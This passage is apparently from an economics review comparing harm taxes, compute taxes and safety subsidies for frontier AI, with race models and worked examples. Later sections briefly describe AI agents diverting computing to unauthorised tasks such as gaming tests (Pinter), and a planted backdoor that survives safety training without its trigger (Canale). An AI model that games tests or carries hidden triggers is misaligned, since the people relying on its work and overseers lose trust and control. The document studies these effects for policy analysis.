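The harm tax also depends most on information that governments lack. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive harm taxes that would make AI use efficient, but stress that they would be hard to implement. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier warnings that corrective taxes are ineffective when the social cost is hard to estimate, or when the government cannot account for everything that affects expected harm. It notes that other taxes can still help by raising money to deal with the damage.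 If governments cannot measure harm but can verify some safety measures, the realistic choice is between an output tax and a safety payment, which perform almost equally well in the example when each is set at its best rate.

### Where the assumptions matter most

Developers have some private reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one AI model to several firms, which then compete in quantities. Accidents cost these firms money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the provider and the firms can reduce the risk by collecting more data for safety training.

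In this model, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer AI model lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from rivals. The provider may spend too little because it must share the benefits of safer AI models with the firms. But competition also reduces each firm's profit, and therefore the return on safety, so stronger competition can reduce total investment.

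A similar effect would make the harm tax work better in the two-firm example. If each firm could show its rival how safe its model was before they chose their output, it would invest more in safety to lower its tax bill and win sales. Welfare under the full harm tax would rise from 20.16 to 20.57, still well below welfare under the safety payment.

Tsoy also shows that it matters who receives a safety subsidy. When the provider does more safety work on the model, the firms do less themselves. As long as the firms are still doing some, a small subsidy to the provider mostly replaces their spending, while a subsidy to the firms raises the total. Once the provider does so much that the firms stop, only a subsidy to the provider helps. A government could therefore spend a lot on safety research at a frontier developer and merely save the developer's business customers money.

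Production subsidies may not reach users either. In the two-firm example, a $2 subsidy lowers the price by $1.33. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that the price can rise. It models two developers that license their models to another company, with a subsidy for each unit licensed. Under some conditions, the subsidy leads one developer to change its strategy, and the license fee rises by more than the subsidy. Output and welfare then fall, even before deducting the cost to taxpayers. Under other conditions, the developers, the company and its customers all gain before that cost is deducted.

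Treating output as compute also hides the difference between compute used to serve customers and compute used for research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In the reference case, customers get 45 per cent and capability research gets 50. Gan also calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of the developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A tax on tasks sold would affect that spending only indirectly, while a training-compute tax would reduce training without directly raising the cost of using existing models. The example therefore probably overstates how much a training-compute tax would worsen the undersupply caused by market power. Some compute also serves both safety and capability, which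 makes it hard to tax one without the other.

Even when no firm has power over prices, the right policy can be a subsidy rather than a charge. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models competitive firms whose AI agents may divert computing from the work their owners want, which makes an economy-wide loss more likely. With a single industry, firms can invest too much in AI, and a small coordinated cut then raises welfare. With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's illustration, more AI capacity at device makers increases the supply of devices and makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so the agents at software firms do more useful work and divert less. In his numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other.

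Pinter's model also casts doubt on safety payments, because extra checking of AI agents need not raise welfare. If every firm spends more on checking, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' reason to divert computing. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can raise welfare, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

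### No complete ranking for frontier AI

No published model appears to rank harm taxes, training-compute taxes, safety subsidies and production subsidies for frontier developers by a single measure of welfare. Tsoy comes closest, comparing fines, safety subsidies and minimum standards for firms with market power. All three can increase safety investment. Fines and strict standards reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies need public money. But Tsoy does not work out which policy gives the highest welfare. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, and its main welfare measure leaves out harm to consumers.

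Other studies cover parts of the question. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* finds that compute subsidies always raise the model provider's profit, but that everyone in its market gains only when computing is relatively cheap. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* compares compute prices and subsidies by the probability of disaster, which leaves out what users gain from AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does consider welfare, but for a race it mainly studies mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer.

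*Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) listed the right mix of subsidies and restrictions among the open questions for economists. Gan's review of the field shows that part of this question was still open in late 2026. It notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, should pay for safety research.

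## What changes when the firms race to be first?

A firm with market power sells too little, but firms in a race are more likely to develop too much, too soon, because each one spends money on speed to win a prize that a rival would otherwise have taken. Society gains nothing when one developer replaces an equally good one as the winner. A production subsidy is the most direct remedy for too little supply, but in a race it could fund more of this rushed development.

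Economists published several models of such races in 2026. The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous and whether fear of a catastrophe slows the firms down. The answers affect how well a tax or subsidy would work.

### Speed or safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. They measure risk as the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody has built it.

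In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the risk. Each firm can expect to gain when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, but beyond that level they all keep racing even though each can expect to lose.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

- The first firm to build AGI wins $100 billion if its AGI is safe.
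- If the AGI causes a catastrophe, every firm loses $100 billion, whoever built it.
- A winner that put 20 per cent of its resources into speed has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and so on for other shares.
- With a small budget, a firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take five years on average. With a large budget, four times the size, it would take 15 months.
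- Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

If each of *n* firms puts a share *x* of its resources into speed, its expected payoff when AGI arrives, in billions of dollars, is

100 × [(1 − *x*)/*n* − *x*].

No firm can gain by changing its own share when

(3*n* − 1)*bx*² + [4 − (*n* − 1)*b*]*x* = 1,

where *b* is 2 for small budgets and 8 for large ones.

| Number of firms | Risk with small budgets | Risk with large budgets | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives (large budgets) |
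|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 15.5% | $69 billion |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.6% | $18 billion |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 26.9% | −$9 billion |
| 6 | 28.1% | 29.0% | −$17 billion |

With four firms, each expects to lose $9 billion when AGI arrives. A firm that left the race would do worse, because the other three would still build AGI, with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. It would expect to lose $25 billion and have no chance of the prize. Dziuda likewise explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds every firm lets each one slow down without falling behind.

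In the example, the critical number of firms is two plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. That makes it three, but it would be four if a catastrophe cost each firm $50 billion. With three or four companies at the frontier, nobody can say whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

Larger budgets always bring AGI forward, but their effect on risk can depend on the number of firms. In the example, they lower the risk with two firms and raise it with four. A firm that wins ends the race and gives up whatever it could have expected if the race had continued. Larger budgets shorten the rest of the race, so firms give that prospect more weight. With two firms the prospect is good, so a firm has more to lose by rushing. With four it is bad because a rival will probably impose the same risk soon anyway, so a firm has less reason to be careful.

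### Which policies slow the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting computing power helps in some markets but can backfire when there are few firms, because extra resources may then make AGI safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

The next table shows the effects of four policies in the example when budgets are large. The speed charge is $0.5 billion a year for each percentage point that a firm's spending on speed adds to its yearly chance of reaching AGI. Firms pay it out of profits, so their budgets stay the same.

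| Policy | Risk with two firms | Risk with four firms |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| Cut every budget to a quarter | 23.2% | 26.3% |
| Charge for speed | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Tax away half the prize | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Make the winner alone pay $100 billion more after a catastrophe | 14.2% | 16.7% |

Cutting budgets reduces both speed and safety, so it mostly delays AGI. With two firms, AGI takes about eleven years instead of three but is slightly more dangerous. The speed charge works with one firm or two because it raises the price of speed without taxing safety, in line with the targeting principle. A training-compute tax would have this effect only if it exempted computing used for safety, and Gan pointed out that some computing serves both speed and safety.

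A grant for safety research has a similar weakness. If the firm that receives it moves its own resources from safety to speed, the grant only enlarges the firm's budget. In the example, this would lower the risk with two firms and raise it with four. A payment for each verified improvement in safety would avoid the problem, because the firm would lose money by cutting back on safety.

Merging four firms into two would lower the risk from 26.9 to 21.6 per cent. But it would also increase the firms' market power, so a government that encouraged mergers for safety would have more reason to subsidise use afterwards.

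Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly. When it does, its rivals slow down too, and everybody can end up better off. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to putting only 15 per cent of its resources into speed. Its rival's share falls from 21.6 to 19.9 per cent, and the risk falls to 17.8 per cent. The firm that commits gains about 1 per cent, but its rival gains 50 per cent. Each firm would therefore much rather the other committed, and a small public payment could be enough to persuade one of them to do so.

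The last option is a cautious public developer. According to UChicago Harris, it provides a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. The example supports the first claim but not the second. If a public developer with a large budget joins two private firms and puts 10 per cent of its resources into speed, the overall risk falls to 20.4 per cent. But the private firms slightly increase the share of their resources they put into speed, to 22.7 per cent, because they face a new competitor.

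### Do more firms always make a race more dangerous?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), from a year earlier and by one of the three economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that a single developer is safest, that two rivals are the most reckless, and that developers become more careful as more rivals enter.

In Polborn's model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The firms can hold a given level of restriction only if

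[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × [*π*/(1 + *π*/*N*)] × *α* ≤ *ε*,

where *N* is the number of firms, *π* is the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and *α* measures how decisive a technological advantage is. On the right, *ε* is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when a firm loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. A higher left-hand side means a stronger temptation to loosen them.

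The first bracket falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals. Polborn notes that two firms are the worst case only if the prize is small. If the gain from winning equals the loss from a catastrophe, three firms are as reckless as two, and if the gain is three times the loss, three are more reckless.

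The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about which firm's product can cause a catastrophe. In the speed-and-safety example, only the winner's AGI can. With four firms, a careless firm has a three-in-four chance of losing, and its carelessness then does no harm. Adding firms therefore weakens the reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, every firm ends up with a working product, and the least restricted one can cause the catastrophe even if its maker loses. A firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's bears the full extra risk, however many rivals it has.

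Today's market looks more like Polborn's model, because several companies sell frontier AI systems, any of which could do harm. If AI starts to improve itself and one developer gets far ahead of the rest, that developer's choices will matter most. A government that expects this outcome has a stronger case for allowing mergers.

Polborn's model also implies that helping the careful firms may achieve nothing. All firms end up with the same restrictions, and only the firm that most wants to win determines how loose those can be. If it refuses a voluntary safety subsidy, the others have to match its restrictions or fall behind. Restrictions have no direct cost in this model, so paying for safety work wouldn't help either. To work, a tax or payment has to change what that firm gains from loosening its restrictions. Even this may fail, because a firm gains nothing by being careful once all its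 rivals have abandoned caution, so an outcome with no restrictions is always possible.

### Releasing too early or too late

The economic models so far treat a race as a single choice between speed and safety. A developer with a finished AI model must instead decide when to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies this decision over two periods. A firm can release its model at once and learn from experience whether it is safe, or it can test the model privately and release it later, although the tests may miss a danger. If the model proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it, which stops the harm.

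With only one firm, the right liability is

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *D* is the harm to society from an unsafe model and *C* is what consumers gain from a safe one for each dollar of profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm, it should pay for half the harm. The firm ignores half the benefit of its model, so making it pay for all the harm would lead it to wait too long. This is the problem Buchanan found with a full tax on a monopolist, applied to timing.

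Competition adds a reason to hurry. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives, because it has collected data from users, improved its next model faster or made switching costly. Suppose that a safe model earns $1 billion per period for a firm that has the market to itself. There is a 20 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, in which case the firm pays $5 billion. Tests would reveal the danger with certainty. Releasing at once therefore loses an expected $200 million:

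0.8 × $1 billion − 0.2 × $5 billion = −$200 million.

The two firms would do best to agree to wait, but neither will if being first is valuable enough. Suppose the first to release keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of half. If the two models always share the same flaws, both are safe with probability 0.8, so moving first adds 0.8 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $240 million to later profit. That is more than the $200 million loss, so neither firm waits, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had waited.

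Similar technology makes this more likely. If the models' flaws were independent, both would be safe with probability 0.64, and moving first would add only $192 million. A firm would then wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would release at once if it expected its rival to do so, because sharing the market also halves the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call rushing to release in response a race driven by the fear of missing out, which can occur even though both firms would prefer to wait.

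A charge on early release could stop the race, but a small one might not. When both models have the same flaws, a firm gains $40 million by releasing early if its rival waits, and $140 million if its rival also releases early. A charge of $50 million would remove the first gain but not the second, so each firm would release early only if it expected its rival to. A charge above $140 million would make waiting the better choice in either case. Raising the liability from $5 billion to more than $6.4 billion would have the same effect. But if tests were less reliable, the higher liability would also discourage some useful releases in the second period.

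Competition can also make firms release too late. Suppose two firms' models share the same flaws, there is a 25 per cent chance they are unsafe, and private tests reveal nothing. Releasing now would lose $500 million in the first period, but if the models proved safe, the firms would earn $1 billion in the second. Together, the firms would expect to gain $250 million. But if the first firm to release keeps only 60 per cent of the market, it would expect to earn $450 million later and lose $50 million overall. Its rival would expect to gain $300 million from that release without taking any risk. So each firm waits for the other, and neither releases its model.

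A subsidy of slightly more than $50 million for the first release would end this deadlock. Whether the deadlock should end depends on the harm to outsiders, because only the firms gain the $250 million. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. The firms' reluctance to go first then protects the public, and a subsidy would remove that protection.

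More precise safety testing can make a premature race more or less likely, so a government that funds it can't assume that releases will come later. Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability correctly, then reducing the advantage of being first and the similarity between firms' technology. Governments may have little control over the last two, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for regulating releases directly according to risk, as the EU's AI Act does. They cite newer work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which an ordinary harm tax fails because the regulator can't observe how dangerous developers believe their own models are.

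### A catastrophe that every firm shares

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm pays for the harm its own model does, so a higher payment makes it more cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this deterrent disappears if a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally. He considers two players who are each ready to deploy AGI. For the one that deploys first and the one that follows, the payoffs are

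leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*,

where *V* is the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the value, *D* the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the leader's cost of deploying.

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so leading is better whenever

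*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players rush to deploy. Suppose that deploying costs $10 billion, AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The players will rush to deploy once AGI is worth $12.5 billion, but the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than $262.5 billion. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys at an expected loss because it thinks the other will deploy if it doesn't. If the catastrophe became twice as costly, the upper limit would rise to $512.5 billion and the lower limit would not change.

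In the speed-and-safety example, by contrast, doubling the loss that every firm shares lowers the risk with four firms from 26.9 to 19.3 per cent, because firms can respond to a worse catastrophe by spending more on safety. Tan's players can only choose who deploys, and the danger is the same whichever player does. His result therefore applies best at the end of a race, when the models are finished and a rival is about to release. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that players who choose whether to start a race can cooperate if they fear a catastrophe more than they value being first.

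A loss that only the leader bears does not cancel out. If the leader had to pay an extra 2*D* after a catastrophe, or $2 trillion in the example, it would not deploy until AGI was worth $512.5 billion, which is also the value at which AGI covers both players' expected losses. But no AI developer could pay $2 trillion. If the leader could pay at most $100 billion, it would deploy once AGI was worth $37.5 billion. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to collect the money either. Tan replies that liability can still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether an unsafe model would cause a survivable accident or something worse.

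Sharing the prize works without anyone paying after a catastrophe. In the example, giving the follower about 49 per cent of the value of AGI would also delay deployment until it was worth $512.5 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a related proposal, in which firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes, so that a firm loses less if another wins the race. But it matters who receives the money. A tax that took part of the leader's prize and gave the follower nothing would have to take about 98 per cent to achieve the same delay, because each dollar moved from the leader to the follower narrows the gap between them by two dollars, while a dollar paid to the government narrows it by one.

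Safety research can make a race worse if its benefits go to one side. Suppose a developer believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. It then thinks that deploying first cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by five percentage points, which is worth $50 billion to it. That exceeds the $10 billion cost, so it would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. It would race faster the more it feared a catastrophe. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their own company as a safer leader than its rivals. Subsidising safety research that all developers can use would avoid widening the safety gap between them.

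### Can the firms stop together?

Tan assumes that a player gains nothing by waiting, because the other will deploy anyway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when that is true. In their model, two firms keep advancing their technology, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out all profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, rising as it advances. Each firm can permanently stop advancing at any time and keep selling what it has built. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

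If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the race always ends by a certain point. Each firm compares the profit growth from another year of development with the risk of disaster in that year. If profits would grow by 10 per cent and the risk is 4 per cent, it continues. Once the growth rate falls to the level of the risk, a firm will stop if its rival has stopped. Both firms know this, so either can stop without fear that the other will carry on. The firms still develop AI at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

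This conclusion depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the news travels very slowly, a firm that stops gives its rival a long lead, and both may continue until disaster. If it travels fast enough, every race ends, and the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, even when neither is one. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

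A training-compute tax could therefore help in a way that does not depend on its rate. To collect it, a government would have to measure how much computing each developer uses for training, and it could tell the others when one of them had stopped. But faster detection does not always help. A firm that stops can expect its rival to notice sooner, but a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can prevent them from stopping early, and only much faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

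## Does taxing training compute make frontier AI safer?

A developer uses computing power both to make its models more capable and to make them safe. Its safety work includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running simulated attacks on it and studying how it reaches its answers. A tax on computing power makes both kinds of work more expensive. If the developer responds by building a less capable model, the danger may fall, but if it also cuts its safety work, that model could be more dangerous than the one it would have built without the tax.

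### When a higher compute price helps

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager work out which effect is larger. Each firm in their model buys compute at a price *r* per unit and uses *x* units for capability and *y* units for safety. These produce performance *P* and safety *S*:

*P* = *B* × *x*^*β*

*S* = *A* × *y*^*α* / *P*^*θ*

*S* is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so *S* = 9 means nine chances in ten. The other letters describe the technology:

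- *α* is the percentage by which safety rises when a firm uses 1 per cent more compute for safety.
- *β* is the percentage by which performance rises when it uses 1 per cent more compute for capability.
- *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent. It measures the safety-performance trade-off.
- *A* and *B* measure how good the firm's methods are.

A firm's chance of winning, *w*, is its share of all the firms' performance. The winner collects the prize only if no firm causes a disaster. If one does, every firm bears a cost *d*. With the prize as the unit of money and *z* as the chance that no disaster happens, each firm maximises

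*zw* − (1 − *z*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

Substituting performance into the safety equation gives

*S* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) × *y*^*α* / *x*^(*θβ*).

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies a firm's safety odds by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles what it produces. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by 0.84, which raises a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster to 11.7 per cent. If *θ* is 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 1.19, which lowers the same 10 per cent chance to 8.5 per cent.

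A tax works in the opposite direction. When identical firms set the gain from another unit of each kind of compute equal to its price, they spend

*ry* = *αz*(*w* + *d*)/(1 + *S*) on safety, and

*rx* = *βz*[*w*(1 − *w*) − *θ*(*w* + *d*)/(1 + *S*)] on capability.

The price does not appear on the right of either line. At a given level of safety, firms want to spend the same amount of money whatever compute costs, so a doubled price halves both *x* and *y* and multiplies the safety odds by 2^(*θβ* − *α*). The firms then adjust their budgets to the new level of safety. With two firms and *α* at 0.5, this changes the size of the effect but cannot reverse it. A higher compute price therefore makes identical firms safer only if

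*θ* > *α*/*β*.

The paper's introduction states this condition backwards, but its formal claim and equations support the version here, as does Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. Jensen and colleagues checked the claim by computing outcomes numerically at many parameter values, but did not prove it. They report the same condition whether any firm or only the winner can cause the disaster.

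The model measures only the chance of a disaster, not what customers gain from AI. It also doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a tax would help by giving safety researchers longer to work.

### Does safety get harder as models grow?

To keep safety constant as capability compute grows, safety compute must grow as *x*^(*θβ*/*α*). A compute tax makes models safer if doubling capability compute means safety compute must more than double. In the example, doubling capability compute would require 2.8 times as much safety compute with *θ* at 1.5, but only 1.4 times as much with *θ* at 0.5.

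Jensen and colleagues did not estimate these numbers. They relied on experiments, mostly from 2020 to 2022, in which performance rose with compute along a regular curve. They assumed that safety follows a similar curve, but had much less evidence for this.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures something close to what the condition requires. In public data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10 per cent success rate grows as model size to the power 0.60, so a model twice as large needs about 1.5 times as much. Canale also trained open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The power was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but that estimate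 is too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so training compute grows faster than model size. These powers would be even lower if measured against training compute. Taken at face value, they imply that a flat compute tax would make AI less safe.

There are good reasons not to apply them to frontier models, about which Canale makes no claim. The powers rose towards 1 among his larger models. He also proves that if different risks grow at different constant rates, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so tests on small models understate how quickly the total burden will grow. Some failures may also go entirely uncorrected. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of five sizes. Training that used the trigger removed it easily, but safety training without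 the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

Other recent studies compare the safety of finished models, so they do not show how much safety work would have kept safety constant as models grew. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between size and safety, although larger models are more vulnerable to attack in most of the open model families it tests. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that safety scores rise with size up to about 4 billion parameters, and that how a model is trained after the initial run matters most overall. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a model's errors are erratic rather than consistent, and finds that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

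So nobody can say which side of the condition frontier AI falls on, and the side may be different for false answers than for hidden goals.

### Exempting compute used for safety

A government could avoid much of this uncertainty by taxing only compute used for capability. If a policy multiplies the price of capability compute by *m* and the price of safety compute by *k*, the safety odds are multiplied, before firms adjust their budgets, by

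*m*^(*θβ*) / *k*^*α*.

A flat tax raises both *m* and *k*, so its two effects conflict. With an exemption, *k* stays at 1 and the tax improves safety whenever more capable models are at all harder to make safe (*θ* > 0). A credit pays developers for each unit of safety compute, and *k* falls below 1 if the credit is larger than the tax on that unit.

The next table applies this to two identical firms, with *α* and *β* at 0.5 and a disaster that costs each firm half the value of the prize. *A* is set so that each firm has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster before the tax. Compute costs $1 per unit and the tax adds another $1. The last row adds a credit of $1.50 for each unit of safety compute, which lowers its price to 50 cents. The figures account for how the firms adjust.

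| Policy | Risk of disaster if *θ* = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Flat tax | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| Tax that exempts safety compute | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Tax with a $1.50 safety credit | 13.9% | 13.5% |

When *θ* is 0.5, the flat tax cuts capability compute by 53 per cent and safety compute by 46 per cent. The exemption cuts capability compute by almost as much (48 per cent) but safety compute by only 8 per cent. The charge for speed in the earlier race example had the same advantage over cutting whole budgets.

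The credit costs the government nothing overall in this example, because the tax on capability compute brings in at least as much as the credit pays out. With *θ* at 1.5 the two amounts are almost equal, so a larger credit would need other public money.

### What the exemption would require

The exemption requires a government to separate the compute a developer uses for safety from the rest. According to Gan's paper on the allocation of compute, cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one for customers. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and some work serves both. In work that Canale reviews, a standard safety method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improved the general test results of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

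If safety work were exempt from a tax on training compute, a developer would gain from describing capability work as safety work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that a broad definition of what to tax catches harmless activity, while a narrow one invites avoidance. For an exemption, the reverse is true, because a broad definition of safety lets developers avoid the tax.

In the example with *θ* at 1.5, the exemption would do better than the flat tax until firms passed off about 74 per cent of their capability compute as safety work. With *θ* at 0.5, it would do better however much they mislabelled, because the flat tax makes matters worse. The $1.50 credit is more vulnerable to mislabelling. If firms mislabelled more than two-thirds of their capability compute, the credit would exceed the tax on it, and the government would be subsidising the work it meant to discourage.

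Compute is also only an input to safety, so a developer could claim the credit for running useless tests. Jensen concludes in a summary of the model that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that taxes or subsidies tied to a firm's conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better. Such a discount would not require anyone to classify computing jobs, but it would require an audit that developers could not pass by training their models specifically to pass it.

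### How much difference does delay make?

A tax on capability compute may also help by slowing development while safety research continues. Gan (2026) models this for three developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and does not present them as estimates.

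At first, each developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety. If every developer raises its safety share to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent. The improvement is limited because five times as much safety compute speeds up learning about safety by only 62 per cent. Half of the initial learning happens without dedicated compute, and extra compute has diminishing returns on the other half.

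A common rule that slows capability research does far more. It stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent, because developers know much more about safety by the time they build the most dangerous models. A safety credit without a tax on capability research would miss most of this benefit. Gan similarly criticises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves each with as much to gain from speed as before.

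Only a very high tax would produce such a delay. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, halving the share of compute used for capability research adds only about four months, because the total supply of compute keeps doubling every six months and research speed rises less than in proportion to compute. By his estimate of how much each month of delay reduces risk, those four months would lower the chance of catastrophe by at most ten percentage points, from 75 to about 65 per cent. To reach 69 months, the tax would have to be close to a ban, making developers cut the share from 50 per cent to less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

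Delay can also increase risk. If the main danger comes from models already in use, and safety knowledge grows slowly, delay prolongs exposure to that danger. Gan's result depends on safety research progressing steadily during the delay.

The compute for extra safety work has to come either from capability research or from customers. In his paper on allocation, Gan finds that taking it from capability research hurts customers less if they would receive less than 63.5 per cent of all compute once development is complete. If they would receive more, delaying development hurts them more than losing compute straight away. The threshold depends on how a developer currently uses its compute. For the developer whose accounts show that it spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on uses other than paying customers, taking compute from capability research hurts customers less in either case.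 This supports taxing training but not customer use.

### Charging the firms that run AI agents

A government could also tax the computing that businesses install to run AI, rather than the computing that developers use to train it. Pinter calculates the effects of such a charge in his model of AI agents that divert computing from the work their owners want. Each agent values the firm's profit, but also a score for some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. If the agents divert *X* units of computing in total, the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy is

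1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is.

With a single industry, firms install too much computing because each ignores two effects of its expansion. Diversion by its agents makes the common loss more likely, and the expansion raises wages, which leads agents at every firm to divert more.

In Pinter's example with two industries, agents at software firms divert 61 per cent of their computing, while those at device makers divert 0.25 per cent. The table shows the effects of a small charge on installed computing, per unit of the charge. The government returns the revenue to households.

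| Effect on | Charge on software firms | Charge on device makers | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at software firms | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Computing at device makers | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Computing diverted by agents | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

The charge on software firms removes computing that agents mostly waste, while the charge on device makers removes computing that they use almost entirely for useful work. The charge on device makers also makes software less scarce, which leads software agents to divert more. The common charge has both effects, but the gain from reducing software firms' computing is larger than the loss from reducing device makers' computing.

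The gains are small. When Pinter sets the charge at 10 per cent of the average cost of installing another unit of computing, the common charge benefits households as much as a 0.047 per cent increase in consumption would. Charging only software firms is equivalent to a 0.078 per cent increase, and charging only device makers is equivalent to a 0.032 per cent decrease.

Pinter repeated the analysis for 27 combinations of how strongly the two kinds of agent value the unauthorised task. A small common charge raised welfare in all 27. Expanding computing at device makers raised it in 25. In 11 of those 25, total diversion also increased, but the extra useful production was worth more than the added risk. A regulator that judged the policy only by total diversion would have misjudged those 11 cases.

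The harm from charging device makers depends on the model's assumptions. If their agents had more opportunities to game tests, expanding their computing could lower welfare. Expansion would also lower welfare if customers could easily replace software with devices and the device makers' agents diverted some of their computing. Pinter warns that setting a separate rate for each industry would require precise estimates of his model. A common charge requires less precise estimates, and in his example it produces about three-quarters of the welfare gain from charging software firms alone.

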